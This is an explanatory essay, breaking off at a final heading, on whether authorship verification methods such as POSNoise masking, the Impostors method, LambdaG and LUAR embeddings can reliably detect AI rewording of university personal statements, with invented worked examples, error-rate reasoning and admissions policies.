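# Can authorship verification reliably detect AI rewriting of personal statements?

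## The question and the terms it needs

Authorship verification means deciding whether the person who wrote one set of texts also wrote another text. It relies on stylometry, the measurement of writing style through features such as function words ("of", "but", "which"), punctuation and sequences of characters. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual uses of such analysis as studying anonymous literary works, linking accounts across online platforms and detecting plagiarism.

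Authorship verification might also be used in university admissions. Many applicants submit a personal statement, a short essay about themselves and their reasons for applying. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, any of them can have a chatbot reword it. An admissions office with doubts about a statement could compare it with the applicant's schoolwork. The question is whether that comparison can show that AI rewrote part of the statement, and how often it would wrongly flag a statement that AI had not rewritten.

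Take an invented applicant, who drafts this:

> I first got intrested in soil when my grandad's allotment flooded two years running and nothing he planted would come up. I took some of it into school and me and my chemistry teacher tested the pH, which was lower then I expected. It made me wonder what else the water had took out of the ground.

A grammar checker makes four corrections:

> I first got interested in soil when my grandad's allotment flooded two years running and nothing he planted would come up. I took some of it into school and my chemistry teacher and I tested the pH, which was lower than I expected. It made me wonder what else the water had taken out of the ground.

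A chatbot, asked to make the draft sound more professional, goes much further:

> My interest in soil science began when successive floods left my grandfather's allotment barren. Working with my chemistry teacher, I analysed samples and discovered a markedly lower pH than anticipated, prompting me to consider what else the floodwater had stripped from the land.

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the same person wrote a paragraph of the personal statement and the applicant's earlier work, whether AI changed the paragraph's wording, and whether that change broke a rule.

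In one ordinary sense the applicant is the author of all three versions, since the flood, the allotment and the pH test are theirs. A style comparison measures only how closely each version resembles the applicant's other writing. It might well match the draft and the corrected version to the applicant's schoolwork but not the chatbot's version. It could also fail to match a version rewritten by an aunt who likes formal prose. A negative verification result need not identify the true author, as *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) points out for student programmers.

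A match also doesn't rule out AI. *Automatic Authorship Analysis in Human-AI Collaborative Writing* (Richburg, Bao and Carpuat, 2024) used 1,447 sessions in which 62 people wrote stories and arguments with optional suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The verification task was to decide whether the same human had written two sessions. In some versions both texts contained GPT-3's sentences, so "same author" could be the right answer about a text that a machine had partly written. A classifier built on learned representations of authors' styles was best at telling human from machine text, but simpler counts of character sequences performed better at verification.

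Whether the chatbot's version breaks a rule depends on the college. Caltech's *Undergraduate and Graduate Admissions AI Policy* allows applicants to use AI to review grammar and spelling, but treats it as unethical to replace their own voice with AI-generated content or have AI translate an essay. The corrected version is therefore acceptable under that policy, but the chatbot's rewrite is not. Brown University's *Integrity in the Application Process* also permits spelling and grammar review, and affirms the fraud definition of the Common App, the application form that many US colleges share. That definition covers passing off "the substantive content or output" of an AI platform as one's own original work. The chatbot's paragraph is output, but it is arguable whether it is substantive when the facts in it came from the applicant.

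The British guidance is harder to apply. UCAS, the charity that runs the UK's central application service, requires applicants to declare that they have not copied their statement or obtained it from another source, including AI. UCAS's *A guide to using AI and ChatGPT with your personal statement* warns that submitting a largely AI-generated statement as one's own words could count as cheating. It also recommends ChatGPT for checking readability, noting that it may suggest ways to rephrase sentences, and mentions that Microsoft Copilot can draft a paragraph from a few bullet points. An applicant who accepted rephrasings one sentence at a time could end up close to the chatbot's version without any obvious moment of breaking the rule, and even a perfect measurement of style would not settle whether they had broken it.

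### Why personal statements are awkward to test

Common App's *Telling your story* (2025) describes the essay as a chance to tell readers what courses, grades and test scores leave out. UCAS's *How to write your personal statement* sets three questions: why the applicant wants the course, how their studies have prepared them, and what else they have done outside education. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, add that admissions essays have historically also served to show writing ability. A chatbot's rewording matters little to someone reading for motive and experience, but it removes nearly all the evidence of how well the applicant writes.

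Personal statements are short. UCAS allows 4,000 characters across the three answers, which Bangor University's *Personal Statement For UCAS Application* puts at 700 to 800 words. The Common App essay runs from 250 to 650 words, according to Gonzaga University's *First-Year Admission Writing Prompts and Requirements* (2026), and the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied asked for five essays of 250 to 500 words each. A partial rewrite may change only one paragraph. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) lists short texts among the hard cases for authorship analysis, along with collaborative texts, in which several people's styles blend.

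Many personal statements are collaborative to some degree, as they were before chatbots. UCAS tells applicants to expect several drafts, to ask people they trust for feedback and to proofread as many times as they can. In its survey of 2022 applicants, 79% agreed that the statement is difficult to complete without support (Eccleston, 2023, *Five steps UCAS is taking to reform the undergraduate admissions process*). Lee Elliot Major, professor of social mobility at Exeter University, complained in FE Week that many statements are "co-created and polished by advisers, teachers and parents".

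The wording of a personal statement can change considerably with human help alone. *Reforming the UCAS personal statement* (Fryer, Westlake and Jones, 2022) analysed 164 drafts that 83 applicants from under-represented backgrounds sent to an online support project in the 2021/22 school year, before ChatGPT existed. One applicant wrote in an early draft of having "especially agreed" with Al Gore's views on climate and inequality, and in a later draft of having "become intrigued by the socio-economic and political paradigms of climate change". A suspicious reader today might think a chatbot wrote the later version. Fryer and colleagues printed the pair to show a gain in argument, and a single pair cannot show how common such changes are.

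Their interviews suggest that the character limit is another source of distortion. One applicant spent about 15 hours getting the statement under the limit, compared with five or six researching academic topics. This cutting probably affects small connecting words most, and those are among the features that stylometry counts.

A personal statement written without help may still read unlike its writer's other prose. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, a benchmark of German forum posts, reviews and fan fiction, warn against thinking of style as a fingerprint. Style varies with audience, topic, situation and medium, and it changes over the years. A school essay on osmosis and a personal statement for university differ in most of these ways, and few 17-year-old applicants have written anything else that presents them to a stranger in a few hundred words.

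### The methods and the range of AI help

Miralles-González and colleagues define authorship verification as a yes-or-no decision about whether the author of a given set of texts also wrote a target text. The method requires texts known to be by that author, called the known texts, to compare with the target, called the questioned text, which here is the personal statement. Most systems compute a similarity score and compare it with a threshold, but a forensic examiner may instead report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

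Authorship attribution is the task of choosing the most likely author from a list of candidates. The true author is always on the list in closed-set attribution but may be missing from it in open-set attribution, so an open-set method must also recognise when no candidate fits. An admissions office seldom has such a list. Attribution would suit the unusual case where the office had writing samples from each possible writer, for example the applicant, an older sister and a paid tutor.

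An AI-text detector examines only the questioned text and judges whether AI produced or edited it. GPTZero, the commercial detector that Isley and colleagues used, sorts documents into "AI written", "human" and "mixed". Its "AI written" category includes human-written text that AI has rewritten. Even when working as intended, it could therefore give the chatbot's version of the allotment paragraph the same label as an AI-generated essay submitted by someone who had never seen an allotment.

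From the least help to the most, AI can correct spelling, correct grammar, lightly polish a draft, rephrase single sentences, reword the whole draft, write a draft from the applicant's notes, or write one from a bare prompt. "AI rewriting" means that a person supplies the content and a draft, and AI rewords that draft, whether by light polishing or full rephrasing. Drafting from notes does not count, because the applicant supplies facts but no sentences.

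Researchers classify degrees of AI involvement differently. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) has four classes, and counts grammar checking and light polishing as "low" AI involvement and only text that AI has restructured and reworded as "high". In *DetectRL-X* (2026), "polishing" covers both correcting grammar and rephrasing, so both edited versions of the allotment paragraph could carry the same label. *Unibuc* (2026) describes the PAN 2025 text forensics competition as having a single class for human writing that AI later "refined or edited". *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) has a six-level scale of how text is produced, which goes straight from small local suggestions to generation from a prompt and has no obvious place for a human draft that AI has reworded. A detection rate for "polished"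 text therefore means little unless we know what the AI changed.

### Error rates and what "reliably" requires

Suppose a method examines 1,000 statements, of which AI has rewritten 200. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI-rewritten | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not AI-rewritten | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of AI-rewritten statements that the method flags, 120 out of 200, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of the other statements that it flags, 40 out of 800, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all statements that AI has rewritten, 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. One in four of the flagged statements (40 of 160) was not rewritten by AI, a proportion that depends on the base rate as well as on the method. A statement that the aunt rewrote entirely still belongs in the second row, because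 AI did not rewrite it.

Verification research often uses these terms the other way round. Kiefer and colleagues, following earlier work, treat "same author" as the positive result. A false positive then means crediting a person with a text they did not write, and wrongly flagging an honest applicant's statement is a false negative. For admissions, it is clearer to use "false positive" for a statement that is wrongly flagged.

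Both rates change with the threshold, since a stricter threshold produces fewer false accusations but more missed rewrites. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a method scores a random positive text above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a study by Isley and colleagues, admissions staff who rated how likely essays were to be AI-written reached an AUC of 0.70. This means they would rate a random AI essay as more suspect than a random human one about seven times in ten, counting ties as half. GPTZero supplied the labels, so the figure measures agreement with a detector. An AUC does not give the false positive rate at the threshold an office would use, and two methods with the same AUC can have quite different rates there.

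A method is reliable if its error rate is known, the rate holds for this kind of text, and the rate is low enough for the decision that depends on it. Measuring the rate requires texts whose history is certain. Isley and colleagues came fairly close to this with essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and GPTZero flagged virtually none of them. That result, for one detector on one programme's essays, does not show how well authorship verification would work on the same applicants. Similarly, a good authorship verification score on German fan fiction does not show how well the method would work on personal statements.

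The acceptable false positive rate depends on what happens after a statement is flagged. Eccleston put the number of people applying through UCAS each year at over 700,000. If 700,000 applicants all wrote their own statements, a false positive rate of 1% would flag 7,000 of them. That might be acceptable if a flag led only to a second reading or a request for earlier drafts. But Caltech may rescind an admission for breaking its AI guidelines, and the certification that Common App applicants sign allows for expulsion and revocation of a degree. For penalties like those, 7,000 wrong flags would be far too many, and an admissions office that does not know its method's error rate on personal statements cannot tell whether that rate is above or below 1%.

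## How authorship verification compares a statement with earlier writing

An examiner comparing the allotment applicant's statement with earlier writing first collects texts the applicant is known to have written. The website of *idiolect*, forensic software that the linguist Andrea Nini released in 2024, describes the usual next steps. The examiner masks words that reveal the topic, then runs a comparison method and tests it on texts whose authors are known. After this test, the examiner scores the statement and converts the score into a likelihood ratio.

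Known texts show how the applicant writes, but not how unusual that way of writing is. If a quarter of the phrases in the statement also occur in the applicant's schoolwork, this means little until we know how many would occur in a classmate's. Halvani, Winter and Graner (2019), in *Unary and Binary Classification Approaches and their Implications for Authorship Verification*, call verification a one-class problem because the only class to learn from is the known author. Most methods therefore use other people's writing for comparison. N-gram tracing and neural embeddings use it to interpret the score afterwards, while the Impostors method and LambdaG use it to calculate the score.

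### Masking the topic

Two essays about soil will share words such as "drainage" and "pH" whoever wrote them, so shared vocabulary can reflect topic rather than authorship. Counting short sequences of characters does not avoid this problem. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "f th", which occurs in "if the" and "of the" but also in "grief therapy". *POSNoise* (Halvani and Graner, 2020) warns that a verification method that does not control for topic can end up classifying texts by topic instead. It might then match a chemistry applicant's statement to someone else's chemistry coursework, or fail to match it to the applicant's own essay on *Macbeth*.

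POSNoise is their remedy. A program labels each word with its part of speech, then keeps every word or phrase on a fixed list: function words, contractions, linking phrases such as "of course", and verbs with little meaning of their own, such as "get" and "make". It replaces the remaining nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, along with names and digits, with a symbol for their class. Punctuation stays, as do interjections and numbers written out in words. With N for a noun and V for a verb, the last sentence of the applicant's draft and the matching part of the chatbot's version become roughly:

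> It made me V what else the N had took out of the N.

> V me to V what else the N had V from the N.

The masked text no longer mentions soil or water, but it keeps the draft's "had took". Masking would remove the misspelling "intrested", because the symbol replaces the whole word. It would keep the mistaken "then" in "Lower then I expected", which the grammar checker changed to "than". So even a grammar check, which Caltech permits, can alter the masked text.

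*Authorship Attribution Using Text Distortion* (Stamatatos, 2017) proposed an earlier technique, which keeps only the most frequent words of the language and replaces the others with asterisks. Halvani and Graner compared it with POSNoise using six verification methods on seven collections of texts, and POSNoise was more accurate in 34 of the 42 comparisons. However, the labels for word classes may not matter much, since accuracy hardly changed when Nini and colleagues replaced them with asterisks in LambdaG.

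Masking probably cannot remove the topic completely. A lab report calls for different grammar from a story, and Miralles-González and colleagues cite research in which several features thought to be topic-neutral varied with topic.

### N-gram tracing

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive items, here characters, with spaces included. The draft's phrase "me and my chemistry teacher" contains the 9-gram "me and my", and the grammar checker's "my chemistry teacher and I" does not. N-gram tracing measures how many such sequences two texts share. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, run it on masked text with character 9-grams and the Simpson coefficient:

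> similarity = distinct n-grams that occur in both texts ÷ distinct n-grams in whichever text has fewer

Suppose the masked statement has 2,800 distinct 9-grams, the applicant's schoolwork has 12,000, and 700 occur in both. The similarity is 700 ÷ 2,800, or 0.25. Dividing by the smaller number keeps the schoolwork's extra length from counting against the applicant. But it also means that adding schoolwork can raise the score and never lower it. Each added page is another chance of a match, so a similarity of 0.25 is weaker evidence with ten essays than with two.

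Researchers first used n-gram tracing for attribution, which assigns a text to the candidate whose writing overlaps with it most. Verification has no rival candidates, so the examiner has to use other pairs of texts, similar in kind and length, to learn how much overlap to expect.

### The Impostors method

Koppel and Winter (2014), in *Determining if two documents are written by the same author*, dealt with the missing rivals by supplying some. Their impostors are texts by other people that resemble the known text in kind. For the applicant, these might be school essays by other 17-year-olds. The procedure runs as follows:

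1. Collect a set of impostor texts.
2. Pick a random subset of the features, which in the original method are the most frequent sequences of four characters, and ignore the rest.
3. Measure how similar the questioned text is to the known text and to each impostor on those features alone.
4. Record whether the known text came closest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The score is the share of trials in which the known text came closest.

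A common measure for step 3 is the min-max similarity. For each feature, take its weighted frequency in each text. Then:

> similarity = sum of the smaller frequencies ÷ sum of the larger frequencies

Identical profiles score 1, and profiles with no feature in common score 0.

Using random subsets of features guards against a match that depends on only a few of them. If the statement resembles the schoolwork only because both overuse "however", the resemblance disappears in every trial that leaves out the sequences in that word. *Authorship verification with the package stylo* (Eder, 2018) quotes the underlying idea, which is to test whether two texts are significantly closer to each other than to other documents across many such subsets.

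Here is an invented example with three impostors and five trials. Each number shows how similar the applicant's statement is to the text named at the top of the column.

| Trial | Applicant's essay | Impostor A | Impostor B | Impostor C | Rank of applicant's essay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 1 |
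| 4 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 3 |

The applicant's essay came closest to the statement in three of five trials, so the score is 0.6. If the essay were no closer to the statement than a typical impostor, it would come closest in about one trial in four.

The original scoring counts second place in trial 2 and third place in trial 5 as equal failures. The ranking-based version in *An Improved Impostors Method for Authorship Verification* (Potha and Stamatatos, 2017) uses the rank itself. If each trial scores one divided by the rank, the five trials score 1, ½, 1, 1 and ⅓, an average of 0.77. This version also favours the impostors most similar to the known author's texts, which makes a high rank harder to achieve. Zeng and Nini ran it with 300 features, 100 impostors and 25 trials.

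Because the trials are random, two runs on the same statement can give different scores. Halvani and colleagues therefore consider it essential to run such methods several times and report the average and spread. An applicant whose score is near the threshold could pass on one run and fail on the next.

The choice of impostors matters more. Nini and colleagues describe earlier tests by Halvani in which the method judged 92% of chat logs correctly when the impostors were also chat logs. Accuracy fell to 74% with blogs as impostors, and to 54%, close to chance, with business emails or academic articles. If an office used newspaper columns as impostors for a teenager's essay, almost any other teenager's statement might be closer to the essay than to the columns, and the method would wrongly report a match.

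### LambdaG

LambdaG, a method introduced by Nini and colleagues, compares how well the applicant's grammatical habits and those of people in general explain each word in the questioned text. It is based on the theory that people store frequent word sequences as ready-made units, and that these units differ from person to person. For example, one academic may habitually write "it is known that" and another "it is well established that". Nini and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain which sequences a writer stores in this way.

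The method first masks all the texts with POSNoise, then builds a grammar model from the applicant's known texts. The model is a table of probabilities for the next token (a word, punctuation mark or masking symbol) given up to nine preceding tokens in the same sentence. Few nine-token sequences recur, so a technique called Kneser-Ney smoothing blends in estimates from shorter sequences and ensures that no token has a probability of zero.

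Next, the method draws sentences at random from a reference collection of other people's texts, as many as the applicant's known texts contain, and builds a second model from them. It repeats this 100 times. Each token in the questioned text then gets a score, and the scores add up:

> λ(token) = average, over the 100 reference models, of log [probability under the applicant's model ÷ probability under the reference model]

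> λ(statement) = sum of λ(token) over every token in the statement

Suppose the applicant's model gives "my" a probability of 0.40 after "me and", and the reference models give it 0.10. The ratio is 4, and its base-10 logarithm, about +0.6, is added to the score. If both give "of" the same probability after "out", that token adds nothing, however often the applicant uses it. The chatbot's ", prompting me to consider" has a verb after a comma. If the applicant's model gives a verb there a probability of 0.01 and the reference models give it 0.05, the token adds about −0.7.

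If a statement mixed the applicant's sentences with a chatbot's, its total score would include contributions from both, and these could cancel out. But because the total is a sum, the examiner can also look at the contributions separately. Nini and colleagues colour the tokens that contribute most and rank sentences by their scores. In one forum post, the features that pointed to the author included "as a" plus a noun at the start of a sentence, and in another, the construction "get … to do what". The researchers use these displays to explain why a text matched its author, which is easier than showing that one paragraph came from somewhere else.

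LambdaG also depends on its reference texts, though apparently less than the Impostors method. When Nini and colleagues analysed chat logs with academic papers as the reference, accuracy fell by 0.27 but stayed above chance. They still advise using reference texts that match the case as closely as possible.

### Neural style embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. In a style embedding, texts by the same author should have similar lists. LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), which Rivera-Soto and colleagues introduced in 2021, splits a text into 16 equal segments and takes a random chunk of 32 consecutive tokens from each. A pretrained language model turns these chunks into numbers, and further layers weigh the chunks and combine them into one list of 512 numbers. The version that Nini and colleagues used was trained on more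 than 300 million Reddit comments by a million users.

LUAR learns by contrast. During training, the network receives pairs of texts and a penalty for placing them badly. In the variant that Nini and colleagues used to adapt LUAR to masked text, *d* is the distance between the two embeddings:

> penalty = d, if the same person wrote both texts

> penalty = 2 − d, or zero if d is more than 2, if different people wrote them

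Reducing the total penalty draws each author's texts together and pushes different authors' texts apart. After training, the network can embed texts by people it has never met in training, including an applicant. A common way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

> similarity = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

A similarity score is hard to interpret on its own. *PersonalBench* (2026) applied LUAR to blog posts and found an average similarity of 0.756 for texts by the same author and 0.626 for texts by different authors, so even posts by different people score as fairly similar. More text helps considerably, with the AUC rising from 0.76 for single posts to 0.96 for five pooled posts. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports the same two AUCs and pools five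 posts on each side of the comparison. An admissions office might pool five school essays, but it has only one personal statement to compare them with.

LUAR may also pick up what a text is about. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024) notes that its training does not force the paired texts to share a topic, so the embedding holds content as well as style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), which studies the same family of embeddings, says that separating the two completely may be impossible. Zeng and Nini did not mask texts for LUAR because it relies on the meanings of words. An examiner who used LUAR on unmasked texts could not tell how much of a match came from soil science rather than style. The examiner also could not use LUAR's 512 numbers to show the applicant which phrases mattered, as they could with LambdaG's scores.

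Miralles-González and colleagues compare two texts without training on labelled authors. They have a language model paraphrase each text in a neutral style. They then measure how well a model can predict the original wording of one text from its paraphrase when given the other text and its paraphrase as an example. The more the example helps, the more similar the styles. But how predictable a text is also depends on its length, topic and genre. One of their corrections is to repeat the measurement with each of a set of other texts as the example and subtract the best result, so that these texts serve as impostors. They drew the impostors from the same collection as the test cases, and acknowledge that this is not feasible in real use.

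### From a score to a likelihood ratio

The four methods produce scores on different scales, so an Impostors score of 0.6, an n-gram overlap of 0.25 and a LUAR similarity of 0.70 cannot be compared directly. None of them is a probability that the applicant wrote the statement. Calibration puts the scores on a common scale.

To calibrate the scores, the examiner applies the chosen method to many pairs of texts whose authorship is certain, some by the same person and some by different people, and sees how often each score occurs in the two groups. Suppose 30% of same-author pairs score about 0.6 on the Impostors method, but only 3% of different-author pairs do. A score of about 0.6 is then ten times as probable if one person wrote both texts, so the likelihood ratio is 10.

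With few pairs, such percentages are erratic. Nini and colleagues, like Zeng and Nini, fit a smooth curve by logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the ratio a straight-line function of the score:

> log₁₀(likelihood ratio) = a + b × score

If the calibration pairs gave *a* = −2 and *b* = 5, the applicant's score of 0.6 would give a base-10 logarithm of 1, and therefore a ratio of 10. A score of 0.4 would give a ratio of 1, which favours neither side, and a score of 0.2 would give a ratio of one tenth.

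LambdaG needs this step too, although its raw score is already a logarithm of a ratio. Adding up hundreds of tokens as if each were independent evidence can produce absurdly large totals. Nini and colleagues measure the damage with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises a system for strong evidence in the wrong direction:

> cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

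A likelihood ratio (LR) of 10 receives a penalty of 0.14 if the same person wrote both texts and 3.46 if not. A perfect system has a penalty of 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1 has a penalty of 1. On the twelve collections that Nini and colleagues tested, LambdaG's raw scores had penalties between 1.6 and 18.0, so using them without calibration was worse than having no evidence. After calibration, the penalty ranged from 0.25 for chat logs to 0.89 for scientific papers, where the ratios provided very little information.

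A ratio of 10 does not mean that the odds are ten to one that the applicant wrote the statement. Those odds also depend on what the office had reason to believe beforehand:

> odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × likelihood ratio

Suppose the office starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the applicant wrote the statement. A ratio of 10 raises them to 90 to 1. A ratio of one tenth, equally strong evidence against the applicant, lowers them to 0.9 to 1, or a 47% chance that the applicant wrote it. If the office had started at even odds, the same ratio would leave a 9% chance. Because the conclusion depends on the starting odds, as Nini and colleagues explain, a forensic expert reports only the ratio, and the court supplies the prior odds and the verdict. In an admissions office, the same few people would probably do both jobs.

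What the ratio measures also depends on the pairs used to calibrate it. Ordinary verification compares the possibility that the applicant wrote the statement with the possibility that another person did. A chatbot's rewording of the applicant's own draft fits neither possibility well. To get a ratio for AI rewriting, the examiner would need some pairs that match a person's known texts with that person's unaided statement, and others that match them with an AI-reworded version of the same statement. A low ratio from ordinary pairs could also result from a relative's help.

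### What an admissions office would need

The amount of text is not the main obstacle. In the collections that Nini and colleagues tested, the known texts in each case averaged between about 140 tokens (restaurant and hotel reviews) and 2,300 tokens (question-and-answer posts). Zeng and Nini's Twitter tests used 2,000 tokens of known text and 500 of questioned text for each author. Three or four school essays would supply 2,000 tokens, and a full-length personal statement is longer than 500.

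An admissions office rarely has an applicant's school essays. A standard UCAS application contains the statement, grades and a reference from the school, but no coursework. Some US colleges ask for extra essays, which the office could compare with the main one. These are similar in kind, but the applicant probably wrote them in the same months, with the same tools and helpers.

If AI reworded all of an applicant's essays, they may match one another, and the comparison will treat the chatbot's style as the applicant's. Another applicant might have had AI polish two minor essays but written the main statement alone because it mattered most. That statement could wrongly look suspect because it differs from the other two. The comparison can show that the essays differ, but not which is the applicant's own prose.

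Schoolwork has a similar problem. An applicant who turns 18 in 2027 was about 13 when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any of their writing that certainly predates ChatGPT is a child's. More recent homework may contain AI rewording, a parent's edits or a teacher's corrections. Nini and colleagues mention the same difficulty with the news articles they used, because editors may have changed the reporters' style before publication and there is no record of which sentences they changed. Work written under supervision would be more trustworthy, but a timed exam answer is a very different kind of writing from a personal statement.

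The known texts also need to resemble one another. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), which used online reviews, recommends excluding writers whose reviews don't show a stable style. An admissions office can't exclude an applicant for writing differently in history and biology.

Texts by other people are easier to find. Many universities will have received thousands of personal statements before November 2022, and they could use these as reference texts for LambdaG if they kept them and data-protection rules allow it. For the Impostors method, the impostor texts should resemble the known text, so an office that compared statements with schoolwork would also need other pupils' schoolwork.

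Calibration also requires pairs that match the real task: a person's schoolwork and the same person's statement, with the authorship of both known for certain. An archive of statements alone contains no such pairs. A programme that has long required several essays from each applicant could form same-author pairs from its old files, and could have a chatbot reword some of the essays to represent AI rewriting. That would calibrate a comparison between two application essays. To use it on a new applicant, the programme would still need at least one essay that it knew the applicant had written without AI.

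## What statistical theory says about detecting a partial rewrite

Suppose an admissions office has three essays that the allotment applicant wrote under supervision, and they look nothing like the personal statement. The comparison gives a likelihood ratio of one hundredth, which is strong evidence that the statement does not come from the applicant writing as they did in the essays. It is not yet evidence that a chatbot reworded the statement, because the mismatch could also come from a tutor, a translator, two years of growing up, or the change from exam answers to writing about oneself.

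A rejection does not distinguish AI rewriting from any other way of producing the text. To support an accusation of AI use, the result has to be more probable under AI rewriting than under the innocent explanations. Suppose a low score turns up in 60% of AI-reworded statements, 5% of unaided ones and 50% of those that a tutor has edited. An office that compared AI rewriting only with unaided writing would report that the score is 12 times as probable under AI rewriting. Compared with a tutor's editing, it is only 1.2 times as probable.

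Adding an AI-text detector may not settle whether AI rewrote a statement, because human editing can also change detector scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found this effect in academic manuscripts by comparing versions from before and after professional editing.

Even sound evidence that AI reworded a statement would not show who was responsible. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) treats what a particular person did as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. If the applicant's father pasted the draft into a chatbot and sent back the result, AI reworded the statement, but the applicant may never have used a chatbot.

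### Treating the AI as the known author

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection*, argue that verification is nevertheless the right model for detecting AI text. Most detectors, they say, work like attribution with two candidates, "human" and "AI". A detector trained to separate one person, A, from a chatbot must assign a text by a second person, B, to either A or the chatbot, and if it chooses the chatbot, B is wrongly accused. Adding B's writing to the training data protects B but not the next person, and no collection can represent everyone who might write. Verification, which they propose instead, judges whether a text is close enough to samples from one known source.

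In their own tests, detectors trained on the output of other models almost never detected texts generated by o1, a 2024 OpenAI model.

The argument is sound, but it treats the AI as the known source, whereas in admissions the known source is the applicant. A match with known AI output would be some evidence of AI involvement, but a mismatch with the applicant's schoolwork still would not be.

An office could run both comparisons, but a reworded draft may match neither source well. The detector in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) separated human drafts from direct AI output with an AUC of 0.94. After AI had heavily edited the same drafts, the AUC fell to 0.78, so the edited drafts were more like AI output but still distinguishable from it. A verifier built to recognise direct AI output could therefore miss many rewrites. Bevendorff and colleagues say that their framing "warrants more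 caution, not less".

### A ceiling on every method

Even a perfect method cannot separate two kinds of writing that overlap. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how little they overlap. Let P be the probability of each possible passage when the applicant writes unaided, and Q its probability when AI has reworded the passage. Then:

> TV = ½ × sum over all possible passages of |P(passage) − Q(passage)|

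TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no passage could come from both. It is also the largest gap between P and Q for any set of passages. Since every method flags some set of passages, this limits what any method can do:

> true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turn this into a limit on the AUC, which is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under it gives:

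> AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of texts is 0.5, the AUC cannot exceed 0.875. Catching 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others requires a TV of at least 0.89. For many pairs of distributions, even the best method's AUC is below the upper limit for their TV, but it is always at least ½ + TV/2.

Bevendorff and colleagues object that the argument is tautological because it would apply to any classification task. That is true, but it does not make the limit wrong. They also object that TV depends on the features a method uses. But Sadasivan and colleagues define TV over whole sequences of text, and features computed from a text cannot hold more information than the text, so the ceiling applies whichever features a method uses. Finally, Bevendorff and colleagues object that the argument treats human writing as uniform,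 but the theorem does not require this, because P can be a single person's writing.

The objections more seriously weaken the prediction that detection must get harder as AI improves. That prediction requires TV to keep shrinking, which Sadasivan and colleagues tested only on artificial data and on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Nobody has measured TV for personal statements, so any value used for them is an assumption.

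### What a partial rewrite does to the ceiling

Now suppose AI rewords only a share *e* of the applicant's passages, chosen at random. A passage from the resulting statement comes from P with probability 1 − *e* and from Q with probability *e*, so its distribution is the mixture:

> M = (1 − e) × P + e × Q

Subtracting P leaves:

> M − P = e × (Q − P)

Every difference is *e* times its former size, and so is their sum:

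> TV(M, P) = e × TV(Q, P)

If the full TV is 0.8 and AI rewords a fifth of the passages, the TV for one passage falls to 0.16.

| | AI rewords every passage | AI rewords one passage in five |
|---|---:|---:|
| TV for one passage | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Highest possible AUC | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Highest true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | 85% | 21% |

These limits apply to a passage picked at random from the statement. A passage that AI reworded is still as far from the applicant's own prose as before, but the examiner does not know which passages those are. Light polishing makes detection harder because it leaves many sentences that the applicant could plausibly have written, so even the full TV is below 0.8.

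Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, studied the reverse case, finding human edits in an article written mostly by AI. They consider this much harder than telling a fully AI-written document from a human one, since the edits are few, short and in unknown places. Their method scores each sentence by how unlikely it is under a language model and calculates how often AI would write a sentence at least that unlikely. A statistic called Higher Criticism then tests whether the document contains more of these unusual sentences than chance would produce. It is sensitive to a few unusual sentences that an average over the whole document could hide.

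Kashtan and Kipnis expect many of their insights to carry over to AI text inside human writing. But to test an applicant's statement, the examiner would need to know how surprising the applicant's own sentences usually are. Kashtan and Kipnis used 20,000 AI samples to see how the scores vary with sentence length, while three school essays might supply a hundred sentences. Sentences of about ten tokens or fewer were of no use to Kashtan and Kipnis's method.

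### Whether more text restores detectability

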